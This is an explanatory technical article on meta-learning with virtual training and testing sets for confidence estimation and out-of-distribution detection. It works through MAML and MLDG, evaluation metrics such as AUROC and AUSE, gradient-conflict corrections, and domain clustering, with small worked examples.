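# Meta-learning for out-of-distribution detection with virtual training and testing sets

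## What must a detector do when inputs differ from its training data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. A neural network returns an answer to any input of the right format, and the answer may give no sign that the input was unusual. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A detector scores each answer so that a person or a larger system can set aside the doubtful ones. But most detectors also learn from data, often the same data as the model, and they tend to fail on the same unusual inputs. To address this, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, proposed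 repeatedly splitting the training data into virtual training and testing sets that deliberately differ, and training the detector so that a training step using one set also improves its performance on the other.

A depth-prediction model takes a single photograph and estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. In *SLURP*, Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021) trained such a model on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and froze its parameters. They then trained a second network that takes both the photograph and the depth map and estimates the error at each pixel. This network needs the photograph because some errors can't be detected from the depth map alone. For example, if the depth model misses a small, distant object, that object is visible only in the photograph.

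Qu and colleagues call the frozen depth model the task model and the second network the confidence estimator. The estimator is trained to predict a correctness label, which is 1 if the task model's prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. For depth, they count a pixel as right if the prediction is within 25% of the true distance, and a whole photograph as right if its pixels are off by less than 25% on average. If a wall is 20 metres away, a prediction of 23 metres gets a 1 and a prediction of 30 metres gets a 0. (Yu and colleagues trained on the absolute error, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and used the yes-or-no cut-off for testing.) Correctness labels require measurements of the true distance, which aren't available on the road, so the estimator has to work without them there.

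### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Researchers use the name OOD detection both for flagging unfamiliar inputs and for estimating whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a depth model trained only on clear-weather photographs makes a correct prediction for a foggy street. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the photograph because fog is new, but a confidence estimator should give it a high score because the prediction is correct. If the model misjudges the distance to a far-off cyclist on an ordinary sunny street, only the confidence estimator should signal a problem, since the input is familiar.

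In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the same simple score on the two problems, using the probability that a classifier assigns to its top choice. It worked fairly well for each, which may have made it easier to confuse them later. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued that most work on OOD detection states the goal of catching a classifier's failures but tests methods against an "outlier label" (whether the input comes from elsewhere) instead of a "failure label" (whether the classifier got it wrong). A method then counts as correct when it lets through an ordinary image that the classifier got wrong. The outlier label is also vaguer than the failure label, because there is no principled way to decide how much mist makes a street unfamiliar, whereas the depth prediction is either within 25% or it isn't.

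A method's success at detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence that it will catch misclassified ones, and vice versa. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from both traditions, the popular OOD scores led on images from an entirely different context, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They mostly lost that lead on new classes closer to the old ones, and the classifier's plain top-choice probability clearly beat them on blurred or otherwise altered images of known classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) likewise found that simple probability scores were best at catching misclassified images, while the best scores for unfamiliar images varied with the network and with how far the images lay from the training data.

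Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a harsher criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns whatever features separate its own classes, and it has no reason to learn features that distinguish those classes from everything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector that measures distance in feature space barely beat chance. Part of this objection doesn't apply to confidence estimators, because they are trained to predict whether the classifier is correct, which is the right question. But part of it still applies, because an estimator has to learn what errors look like from the training data, and later errors may look different.

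Qu and colleagues' method estimates confidence, so it should accept the foggy street with the correct depth map. Other researchers use similar training rounds to recognise inputs from unknown classes. That task is also studied as anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, among other names. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe these as fields that developed separately despite their shared concepts.

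### What can change

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define a covariate shift, or input shift, as a change in the distribution of inputs *P(X)* that leaves *P(Y|X)*, the relation between the input *X* and the right answer *Y*, unchanged. For example, if a photo shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, the right answer is still "dog". Fog, rain, another city and another camera also cause covariate shifts.

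New classes, however, leave a classifier with no correct answer. A classifier of cats and dogs can only label a fox "cat" or "dog". Tamang and colleagues classify this as semantic shift, in which *P(Y|X)* itself changes. This is the only case in which the two jobs coincide, because every prediction on an unknown class is a failure. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, OOD benchmarks contain almost only new classes, so they can't test whether a detector would wrongly reject the foggy street. Depth prediction doesn't face this shift in the same form, because the distance to an unknown kind of object is still a value the model can output.

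For a confidence estimator, the share of correct predictions can also change. The depth model of Yu and colleagues placed 95.5% of pixels close enough to the truth on KITTI test photographs. On Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, the figure for the same frozen model was 18.3%. They attribute the drop to KITTI's measured distances, which are sparse and cover only the lower half of the picture, and to the more complicated scenes in Cityscapes. Here the inputs and the share of errors changed together, but using a worse task model on the same photographs would raise the share of errors without changing the inputs.

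### Why errors are scarce in training

Task models are usually good at their task, so the estimator has few examples of failure to learn from. Qu and colleagues cite accuracies above 99% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and above 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the KITTI training set, they report 99.8% correct labels and 0.2% incorrect. The imbalance is probably greater there than it would be on new photographs, because the depth model was trained on that set.

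To see why this breeds overconfidence it helps to know how a network learns. A loss function turns the mismatch between outputs and targets into a single number. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss grows. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

φ′ = φ − α∇L(φ)

Here φ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples. If one label in 500 is a 0, about four in five random batches of 100 contain no errors, so every target in them is 1 and the step pushes scores upward.

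An estimator can also do well by this standard without learning anything useful. Cross-entropy, a common loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. An estimator that outputs 0.998 for every prediction has an average loss of about 0.014 on the KITTI training labels, against 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. It has learned how often the task model errs, but not on which inputs. In a setting where only 18.3% of predictions are right, the same constant output gives a loss above 5. Real estimators are less crude, but they tend in the same direction and give wrong predictions scores that are too high.

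### Measuring a detector

Accuracy doesn't help in judging an estimator under these conditions, because one that marks every prediction as correct would be 99.8% accurate on KITTI's training labels. The usual measures depend on how a detector ranks predictions. Four invented depth predictions, all for surfaces 20 metres away, show how these measures work.

| Confidence score | Correctness label | Depth error |
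|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 m |
| 0.8 | 0 | 6 m |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 m |
| 0.4 | 0 | 7 m |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct predictions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4, there are four pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. The correct prediction scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

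The estimator of Yu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.895 on KITTI. On Cityscapes it fell to 0.400, which is below chance and means that a wrong pixel was more likely than not to get a higher confidence than a right one. The larger number of errors can't explain this by itself, because AUROC depends on how right and wrong predictions rank against each other, not on how many there are of each. A version of the estimator that received only the photograph did worse, at 0.344, and one that received only the depth map did somewhat better, at 0.446, which suggests that the changed appearance of the pictures caused some of the drop.

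However, AUROC does not penalize an estimator for being too confident about everything by the same amount. If the four scores were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the AUROC would still be 0.75.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR-95%-TPR) measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of wrong predictions that pass at the highest threshold that lets through at least 95% of the correct ones. Lower is better. The table has only two correct predictions, so both must pass, and the threshold drops to 0.6. One of the two wrong predictions, the one at 0.8, also passes, so the rate is 50%. This rate can be high even when AUROC is high. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Qu and colleagues, the classifier's own top-choice probability had an AUROC of 91.5% but still let through 47.5% of the errors.

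AUSE (the area under the sparsification error) takes the size of depth errors into account. It compares two curves, each showing the average error of the remaining predictions as more are removed. One curve removes the least trusted predictions first, and the other, the ideal, removes those with the largest errors first. In the table, dropping one prediction leaves an average error of 3 metres either way, because the least trusted prediction also has the largest error. Dropping two leaves 3.5 metres by the detector's order and 1.5 metres by the ideal order, because the detector's order removes a good prediction and keeps a bad one. Dropping three leaves 1 metre in both cases. AUSE is the area between the curves when they are plotted against the fraction removed. Here that area is a triangle 0.5 wide and 2 metres high, so AUSE is 0.5. A detector whose order matched the ideal would score 0.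 Yu and colleagues remove 5% of the pixels at a time within each photograph and average over photographs. They report one version based on squared error (AUSE-RMSE) and one based on error relative to the true distance (AUSE-Absrel).

Where errors are rare, papers often add the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class (AUPR-Error), which is higher when more of the predictions a detector flags are wrong. It is stricter than AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier detected its own mistakes with an AUROC of 97% but an AUPR-Error of 48%, compared with an AUPR-Error of 1.7% for random flagging.

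Jaeger and colleagues point out that all measures based on correctness labels depend on the task model's own mistakes. Changing the task model therefore changes the test, and a method that makes the model worse may add easily detected errors and so score better. Comparisons between estimators are cleanest when they all use the same frozen task model.

### Fine-tuning and meta-learning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on further data, usually a smaller set closer to the intended use. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned both of their networks on Cityscapes. The share of pixels with acceptable depth estimates rose from 18.3% to 90.6%, and the AUROC rose from 0.400 to 0.849. The AUROC gain partly reflects a change in the labels used to score the detector, since the depth model now made far fewer mistakes. Fine-tuning needs labelled examples from the new setting, which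 are often unavailable. A held-out set is labelled data that the original training did not use. Researchers can use it to measure performance on unseen examples, or to tune a detector on errors that the task model makes outside its own training data.

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on the data at hand. Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", also takes into account how well the model performs after a learning step, often on different data. Its best-known early form was meant to find a starting point from which a model could adapt to a new task with few examples. Qu and colleagues use meta-learning without adapting the model at deployment. They take a trial gradient step on a virtual training set, then score the updated model on a virtual testing set with a different share of errors or a different kind of input. They argue that scarce errors and strange inputs are a single problem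 because both require the estimator to work on a distribution other than the one it learned from.

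## How does one round of virtual training and testing work?

Qu and colleagues took their trial step from MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the early method that looks for a good starting point φ for learning new tasks. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it for problems such as recognising a Segway from one or a few pictures. Each round uses a batch of practice tasks. For each task, the algorithm takes a trial gradient step from φ on a few examples and then measures the loss of the new parameters on fresh examples of the same task. It then moves φ to lower the total of these after-step losses:

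minimise over φ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(φ − α∇Lᵢ(φ))

Here i indexes the practice tasks and α sets the length of the trial step. For a real task, the user collects a few labelled examples, takes the same kind of step on them, and then uses the model. The starting parameters don't need to perform well before this step. Finn and colleagues want them to be sensitive, so that a small change in them produces a large improvement on the new task.

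A confidence estimator in a car can't take that last step, because nobody supplies correctness labels in fog. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the trial step to this situation, which researchers call domain generalisation. A domain is a group of data with its own statistics. In one of the paper's tests, the domains were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The model trained on three of these styles, then had to classify objects in the fourth without any training examples of that style or further updates.

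Their algorithm, MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation), differs from MAML in two ways. The trial step and the test use different domains, so the step might use photographs and paintings while the test uses sketches. The objective also keeps the loss from before the step:

minimise over φ: L_tr(φ) + βL_te(φ − α∇L_tr(φ))

L_tr is the loss on the virtual training set, L_te is the loss on the virtual testing set, and β sets the weight of L_te. The extra term L_tr(φ) is included because the final model uses φ directly, without an update step first. An episode is one complete round, from choosing the two sets to updating φ. In *Domain generalization through meta-learning*, Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) describe each episode as a simulated domain shift and identify the lack of target-domain examples as the main difference from ordinary meta-learning.

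Qu and colleagues apply this rule with β = 1 to a confidence estimator, where φ now denotes the estimator's parameters. They build both sets from one dataset, so they don't need ready-made domains.

### Trial step, test and real update

In an example episode for the depth model's confidence estimator, the virtual training batch comes from ordinary training data, so nearly all its correctness labels are 1. The virtual testing batch might contain 40% correct predictions and 60% wrong ones.

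The episode starts with an ordinary gradient step on the first batch:

φ′ = φ − α∇L_tr(φ)

This is the inner step. With so few errors in the batch, φ′ is probably a slightly more confident estimator than φ.

The program then runs φ′ on the second batch and computes L_te(φ′). If the inner step raised all the scores, the loss goes up on the wrong predictions, which make up most of this batch. If the inner step improved the use of a cue that separates right from wrong predictions, such as a blurred edge around a distant object, the loss goes down.

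Finally, the program discards φ′, goes back to φ and makes the real update:

φ ← φ − η∇[L_tr(φ) + L_te(φ − α∇L_tr(φ))]

The gradient is with respect to φ, and η is the learning rate of the real update. Qu and colleagues set α to 0.0005 and η to 0.0001 for depth estimation, and both to 0.00001 for CIFAR-10.

Computing φ′ is useful even though it is then discarded, because φ′ depends on φ. The test loss therefore depends on φ too, and its gradient gives the change in φ that would make the next trial step improve performance on the virtual testing set more, or harm it less. In conventional training, the second batch would not affect what the estimator learns from the first.

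Qu and colleagues explain that an inner step scores well when it relies on knowledge that holds in both batches. A step that relies on nearly every prediction being right scores badly, because that is true in the virtual training batch but not in the virtual testing batch. They add that the virtual testing set only has to differ enough from the virtual training set that the same shortcut can't work on both. It doesn't have to resemble the conditions the estimator will meet later, which nobody knows during training.

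That last claim is not guaranteed to hold, because every batch built from KITTI shares whatever all KITTI pictures have in common, and an estimator can rely on such a feature in both sets without penalty. Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues list among the main difficulties of the approach too little variety in the practice tasks and a real shift much larger than the simulated ones.

### How this differs from a validation split

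Researchers often use held-out data as a validation set, training several versions of a model and keeping the one that does best on it. Qu, Li and colleagues point out in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation (Supplementary)* that this affects the parameters only indirectly. The validation score may lead a researcher to choose another learning rate or stop training earlier, but no gradient from the validation set updates the model. In each episode, the gradient of the virtual testing loss updates the parameters directly. The two virtual sets are also deliberately made different, whereas an ordinary validation set usually follows the same distribution as the training set.

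The virtual testing examples are training data, and the estimator learns from their labels, so a low virtual testing loss at the end of training is weak evidence that the estimator will perform well on a new dataset. A validation set can give a fairly reliable estimate of performance because the model hasn't trained on it, although the estimate becomes less reliable the more versions the researcher compares. Anyone who uses the method still needs separate data for choosing settings like α and for the final test.

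### Why the rule rewards steps that help both sets

A short calculation shows what the inner step adds to the objective. For a small change d in the parameters, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times the change:

L_te(φ + d) ≈ L_te(φ) + ∇L_te(φ)·d

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The inner step is the change d = −α∇L_tr(φ). Putting that in and adding L_tr(φ) gives

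L_tr(φ) + L_te(φ) − α∇L_tr(φ)·∇L_te(φ)

Joint training, which uses both virtual sets at once without an inner step, would minimise only the first two terms. To this order, the inner step adds only the third term. This term lowers the objective when the dot product is positive, meaning the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. In that case, a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one set also lowers it on the other. When the dot product is negative, such a step raises the loss on the other set, and the third term raises the objective.

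Li and colleagues derived this expansion for MLDG and concluded that the rule makes the two losses "descend in a coordinated way". Joint training doesn't favor coordinated descent, so it could lower the total loss by improving quickly on the easier set, even if the other improved very little. The supplement by Qu and colleagues repeats the derivation for confidence estimators. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol and colleagues (2018) found that MAML also combines a joint-training part with a part that increases the dot product, but its two gradients come from different batches of one task.

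There are reasons not to make too much of the third term. For one, a dot product depends on length as well as direction:

a·b = |a||b| cos δ

where δ is the angle between the two gradients. The objective can therefore fall because both gradients get longer, with no change in how well they agree. Li and colleagues tried a variant that divides by the lengths and so rewards only the cosine. They also tried one that drops the joint-training view and penalises the length of the virtual testing gradient after the inner step, on the reasoning that a model that has fully learned the first set should need no further change for the second. Neither variant beat the original on their image benchmark, which suggests that the clean story about direction may not be the whole explanation.

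The third term is also zero wherever either gradient is zero. If two different parameter settings each fit both sets perfectly, the term is zero at both settings and can't favour the better one. It can only affect the route training takes, and therefore which setting training reaches, or which compromise it reaches when no setting fits both sets. Li and colleagues' argument is about the route, because they want the gradients of both losses to point the same way throughout training.

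α is also small. The third term's effect on the update scales with α times the curvature of the losses, which is how quickly their gradients change as the parameters move. With α at 0.0005, this effect is comparable to the gradients themselves only in directions where the curvature is around 2,000. With the CIFAR-10 setting, the curvature would have to be around 100,000. Small changes can add up over many thousands of updates, and the losses of neural networks do curve very sharply in some directions. Still, the expansion alone gives little reason to expect a large difference from joint training, although Qu and colleagues measured one.

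### The price of second derivatives

The real update needs the gradient of L_te(φ′) with respect to φ, and φ′ itself contains a gradient. By the chain rule,

gradient of L_te(φ′) with respect to φ = (I − αH_tr)∇L_te(φ′)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. H_tr is the Hessian of L_tr, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes with each parameter. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

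The program doesn't have to write out that table, because the formula only uses the product of H_tr with a single vector. Finn and colleagues note that standard software can compute this product with one additional backward pass, the sweep through the network that produces gradients. The program also has to keep the inner step's calculation in memory until the real update is done. Ordinary training on the same two batches needs neither the additional pass nor this storage.

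A common shortcut leaves out H_tr and uses ∇L_te(φ′) unchanged. Finn and colleagues included this version in their experiments as a first-order approximation. It keeps the inner step and simplifies the gradient, whereas the expansion above simplifies the objective. Computing the exact gradient of that simplified objective would still require second derivatives.

The shortcut still retains part of the preference for agreement, because the place where it measures the gradient depends on the inner step. For small α,

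∇L_te(φ′) ≈ ∇L_te(φ) − αH_te∇L_tr(φ)

The third term's full gradient contains this correction and a matching one, −αH_tr∇L_te(φ), which the shortcut omits. If the two sets swap roles from one episode to the next, each correction appears half the time, so on average the shortcut includes half of the third term's gradient.

Nichol and colleagues went further with Reptile, which takes several ordinary steps on a task and then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), this saves time and memory compared with MAML, but has a weaker theoretical basis and may perform a bit worse in some settings. All of these methods are also slower than joint training because the computer must finish the inner step before starting the second gradient, so it can't process both batches at the same time.

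### An example with two weights

The effect of each part of the rule is easier to see in a model with only two parameters, w1 and w2. Let the losses be

L_tr = ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

L_te = ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 + 1)²

The best value of w1 is 1 on both sets, so w1 represents a cue that works everywhere. The best value of w2 is 1 on the virtual training set but −1 on the virtual testing set, as if the same cue signalled a correct prediction in one set and an error in the other. If nothing is known about future data, 0 is a sensible value for w2. Here α is 0.5, which is far larger than in practice but makes the effects visible.

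Suppose that training starts with both weights at 0, where each loss equals 1. The gradient of L_tr is (−1, −1), so the inner step moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), where the virtual testing loss is 1.25. The step moved w1 closer to the value that is best for both sets, but it moved w2 away from the value that is best for the virtual testing set. The change in w2 raised the virtual testing loss more than the change in w1 lowered it.

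The first-order expansion misses this change because the gradient of L_te at the starting point is (−1, 1), and its dot product with (−1, −1) is 0. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the next term of the expansion, which is ½α² times a measure of the curvature of L_te along the step. In the example, this term equals the missing 0.25 in the virtual testing loss. It shrinks with the square of α, so at α = 0.0005 it would be 0.00000025.

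To find where the whole process ends up, note that the inner step moves w2 halfway to 1, so that w2′ = 0.5w2 + 0.5. The part of the objective that depends on w2 is then

½(w2 − 1)² + ½(0.5w2 + 1.5)²

Its slope is 1.25w2 − 0.25, which is zero at w2 = 0.2. The same calculation for the other training rules gives these end points:

| Training rule | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| L_tr alone | 1 | 1 |
| Joint training on both losses | 1 | 0 |
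| Episodes, exact objective | 1 | 0.2 |
| Episodes, first-order expansion | 1 | 0 |
| Episodes, exact objective averaged over both assignments of roles | 1 | 0 |

All of the benefit comes from adding the second loss, which moves w2 from 1 to 0, and joint training gets this benefit in full. The inner step adds no further benefit, and under the exact objective it moves w2 slightly back towards the value that suits the virtual training set. This is because the inner step undoes half of any change in w2 before the virtual test, which weakens the influence of the second loss. With α = 1, the inner step would reach w2 = 1 from any starting point, so the virtual testing loss would not depend on the starting value and training would end at w2 = 1, as if there were no virtual testing set.

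Leaving out the second derivatives, as the shortcut does, gives w2 = −⅓, on the other side of zero. That asymmetry also disappears when the two sets alternate roles. At the step size Qu and colleagues use for depth estimation, the exact answer differs from 0 by about one ten-millionth.

So any advantage of episodes over joint training must come from features this example lacks. Here each loss is a bowl with one lowest point and the same curvature in every direction. A neural network's losses have many low points and their curvature varies from place to place, so small changes in the update direction could lead training to a different solution. Training also stops after a limited time, so the result depends more on the path training takes.

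Unequal curvature alone changes the solution. If the w2 part of L_tr is twice as steep, (w2 − 1)² instead of ½(w2 − 1)², joint training gives w2 = 0.33. Episodic training with α = 0.5, averaged over both assignments of roles, gives w2 = 0.71. The inner step has moved w2 closer to 1, the minimum of the steeper loss, and whether this helps depends on the new data.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a neural network. They created nine domains in which the boundary between two classes was a bent version of the same diagonal line, and trained a small network on eight of them. Training on the pooled data produced a boundary that curved in one corner, while MLDG produced one that was almost straight. Pooled training also lacks the inner step, so this suggests that the inner step can help in a network. But the evidence is only drawings of the learned boundaries, and the problem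 was built so that a straight line was the right answer.

### When the gradients conflict

With joint training, the two-weight model ends at (1, 0). The gradients there are (0, −1) and (0, 1), which point in opposite directions and sum to zero. Opposed gradients are therefore to be expected wherever a model's weights are a compromise between two sets that differ.

Qin and colleagues studied detectors that classify recordings as genuine speech or deepfakes, treating each technique for faking a voice as a domain. When the virtual sets differed strongly, the two gradients pointed more than 90 degrees apart in over 43% of training iterations. Using more similar sets produced a much worse detector, so it didn't solve this problem.

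The 43% alone doesn't show that the virtual training and testing sets conflicted more than unrelated sets would, because two random directions are more than 90 degrees apart half of the time. How strongly the two gradients oppose each other also matters. If they do so only weakly, a small descent step along their sum still lowers both losses. The step raises the virtual training loss only when the part of the testing gradient that opposes the training gradient is longer than the training gradient itself.

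The remedy is to remove the opposing part of G. It first appeared in an earlier paper by the same group, *DGS-MLDG* by Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), where the initials DGS stand for domain gradient surgery. When G·F is zero or positive, G stays as it is. When it is negative, the algorithm replaces G with

G_proj = G − (G·F / |F|²)F

and updates the parameters with F + βG_proj. The subtraction makes G_proj perpendicular to F, so that for small steps it neither helps nor harms the virtual training loss. In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The procedure measures G at φ′, after the inner step.

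In the two-weight model at (0.5, 0), the gradient F is (−0.5, −1). The inner step leads to (0.75, 0.5), where the gradient G is (−0.25, 1.5). The dot product of F and G is −1.375. Removing the part of G that opposes F leaves G_proj = (−0.8, 0.4). With β = 1, the plain sum F + G is (−0.75, 0.5), so an update raises w1 and lowers w2. With G_proj in place of G, the sum is (−1.3, −0.6), so the update raises both weights.

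The correction has reversed the change in w2, but it has a weakness. Every sufficiently small update now lowers L_tr, whatever the virtual testing set contains. If the two sets never swap roles, training can stop only where L_tr is flat, which in this model is w2 = 1, the same result as training on L_tr alone. The correction has removed the only influence that brought w2 back to 0. If the sets alternate roles, the updates balance again. The speech detectors are closer to the alternating case because each episode splits the domains again.

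Qin and colleagues leave F unchanged because they regard it as the main learning signal, while G only helps steer the model towards solutions that generalise. Older methods for combining gradients, such as PCGrad, treat the two equally and may alter both. To test whether this difference matters, Qin and colleagues also tried altering F instead of G. They report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. On one test set from the ADD 2023 deepfake detection challenge, the EER was 17.8% for the original method and 20.4% for the reversed version. On recordings collected outside the laboratory, it was 6.5% for plain MLDG, 6.2% for PCGrad and 5.2% for the original one-sided correction. On a collection of fakes made with neural audio codecs, PCGrad did worse than MLDG,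 but the one-sided correction did better.

Another difficulty is noise. Each gradient comes from a small batch of recordings, so F can change direction sharply from one iteration to the next, and the algorithm may detect a conflict that is only an accident of the batch. The later paper therefore compares G with a running average of F:

F_avg ← μF_avg + (1 − μ)F

With μ = 0.99, the average reflects roughly the last hundred iterations. If the noise in different batches is independent, the average has 1/199 of the noise variance of a single gradient. The update still uses the current F. When Qin and colleagues also used the average in the update, the EER on one test set rose from 4.8% to 11.2%. They attribute this to the optimiser already doing its own averaging.

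The running average further lowered the EER on the recordings from outside the laboratory, to 4.7%. With either form of the correction, the share of iterations with conflicts fell to about 30% by the end of training, while under plain MLDG it levelled off at a higher rate. On the test set of ASVspoof 5, one of the three datasets used for training, all three versions did worse than training on the pooled data without episodes, which gave an EER of 8.6%. Plain MLDG had an EER of 9.7%, the one-sided correction 10.2%, and the running average 9.4%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and the need to repeat the experiments with several random seeds, since some of the differences between versions are small enough to be due to chance.

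Their choice of settings leaves it unclear how much the inner step contributed. They tried 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 for α, and 0.001 gave the lowest validation loss. For β they tried 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and 0.5 did best. Both were the smallest values tried, so even smaller ones might have done better, and the method becomes joint training as α approaches 0.

Qu and colleagues add the two parts of their objective without any such correction, which is probably the safer choice for a confidence estimator. When they vary the share of correct predictions, they change it only in the virtual testing batch. The virtual training batch always has the natural share, with almost no errors. F then mostly raises scores, and G lowers them whenever the virtual testing batch contains many errors. A correction that removed the part of G opposed to F would remove much of the pressure against overconfidence that these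 episodes are meant to supply.

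## How are the virtual sets made to differ?

KITTI's photographs aren't divided into labelled groups, so Qu and colleagues have to create the differences between the sets themselves. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), their program randomly splits the data in half. Odd-numbered episodes use one half to vary the share of correct predictions, and even-numbered episodes use the other half to vary the inputs. The split changes every epoch, so over time each photograph is used for both purposes.

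No episode deliberately changes both things at once, although both changed in the move from KITTI to Cityscapes. Training an estimator on the two changes in turn may well still help it handle the combination better.

### Changing the share of correct predictions

The program divides its half of the data again, randomly assigning 60% to virtual training and 40% to virtual testing. It runs the task model on the 40% and records which predictions are correct.

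In each odd-numbered episode, the program draws the virtual training batch at random from the 60%, so the batch has roughly the natural share of errors. For the virtual testing batch, the program picks a random target percentage of correct predictions, from 0 to 100, and selects samples from the 40% to approximately match it. The trial step might use a batch with 83% correct predictions in one episode and 12% in another.

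For depth maps, the estimator scores pixels but the program selects whole photographs. This is presumably why Qu and colleagues also label each photograph as correct or wrong, based on its average error. That label is coarse. If 90% of the pixels in a photograph have a perfect depth and the other 10% are off by 300%, the average error is 30% and the photograph counts as wrong. A virtual testing batch of mostly "wrong" photographs can therefore still contain mostly correct pixels.

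The percentage of errors varies randomly across virtual testing batches so that no single level of confidence suits them all. If it were always 50%, the estimator could adapt to that share as easily as to the natural one.

But the estimator can still learn an average. Suppose 99% of predictions are naturally correct and all batches are the same size. Two consecutive episodes contain four batches. In three of them, about 99% of predictions are correct, and in the virtual testing batch of the odd-numbered episode, 50% are correct on average. Leaving the inner step aside, the best single score for every input under cross-entropy is the average of these four rates, about 0.87. That is too low for normal use, where 99% of predictions would be correct.

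This method may therefore replace overconfidence with some underconfidence. The measures Qu and colleagues report wouldn't detect this, because they depend only on the ranking of the predictions. Anyone who wants a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance that the prediction is correct would have to rescale the scores on separate data with a natural share of errors.

### The same few errors come back

The program can choose any share of correct predictions for a batch, but the errors must be ones the task model actually makes. In a training set of 50,000 images, half go to the odd-numbered episodes, and 40% of that half, or 10,000 images, supply the virtual testing batches. If the task model gets 1% of those wrong, there are only 100 errors to draw on. A batch of 128 with 30% correct predictions needs about 90 of them, so the next batch with a similar share has to reuse nearly the same 90.

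If the odd-numbered episodes go once through the 15,000 virtual training images in batches of 128, there are about 117 such episodes in an epoch. Their virtual testing batches contain 64 errors on average, or roughly 7,500 in total, all drawn from the same 100 images. Each error therefore appears about 75 times per epoch, while each correct prediction in the same pool appears less than once on average.

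The new random split at the start of each epoch helps. The full training set has 500 errors, and each has a one-in-five chance of landing in the virtual testing pool, so averaged over a long training run, each error appears there about 15 times per epoch. That is still a lot of exposure, and a large network could learn to recognise those particular images and do well in virtual testing without having found any general sign of an error. The inner step doesn't prevent this, because one small trial step leaves most of what the estimator has memorised about the images intact.

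The problem gets worse with KITTI's 0.2% of incorrect labels. If that share applied to the 50,000 images, the virtual testing pool would contain 20 errors. A batch of 128 with no repeated images would then have at least 84% correct predictions. To lower that to 30%, the program would have to put each error into the batch four or five times.

Qu and colleagues criticise earlier methods that emphasise rare examples because such methods can overfit to those examples. Their own construction carries some of the same risk. It adds variety to the mix of right and wrong predictions, but not among the wrong ones.

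### Grouping pictures by their statistics

Changing the inputs is harder, because a program can't simply pick a random percentage for how strange they should be. Qu and colleagues follow Matsuura and Harada (2020), who sorted unlabelled data into hidden domains by image style.

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a stack of grids called channels. The values in a channel are high wherever the image contains some pattern, such as a vertical edge. For every channel *c*, the program computes the mean and the standard deviation over all positions in the grid:

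μ_c = (1/HW) Σ x_c(h, w)

σ_c = √[(1/HW) Σ (x_c(h, w) − μ_c)²]

H and W are the height and width of the grid, x_c(h, w) is the value at one position, and both sums run over all positions. The program does this for every convolutional layer of the confidence estimator and joins the results into one list of numbers per image, as Qu and colleagues explain in their supplement.

These statistics capture how strongly and how unevenly each pattern occurs, but not where. For example, a channel with the four values 0, 0, 4 and 4 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Swapping the two halves of the picture changes neither number. If fog halves the contrast, so that the values become 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean stays at 2 but the standard deviation drops to 1. The lists therefore tend to separate pictures by lighting, contrast and texture more than by layout.

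K-means then sorts the lists into six clusters. This algorithm starts with six provisional centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the lists assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The program picks one cluster at random for all the virtual training batches in that epoch's even-numbered episodes. In each of these episodes, it picks one of the other five clusters for the virtual testing batch.

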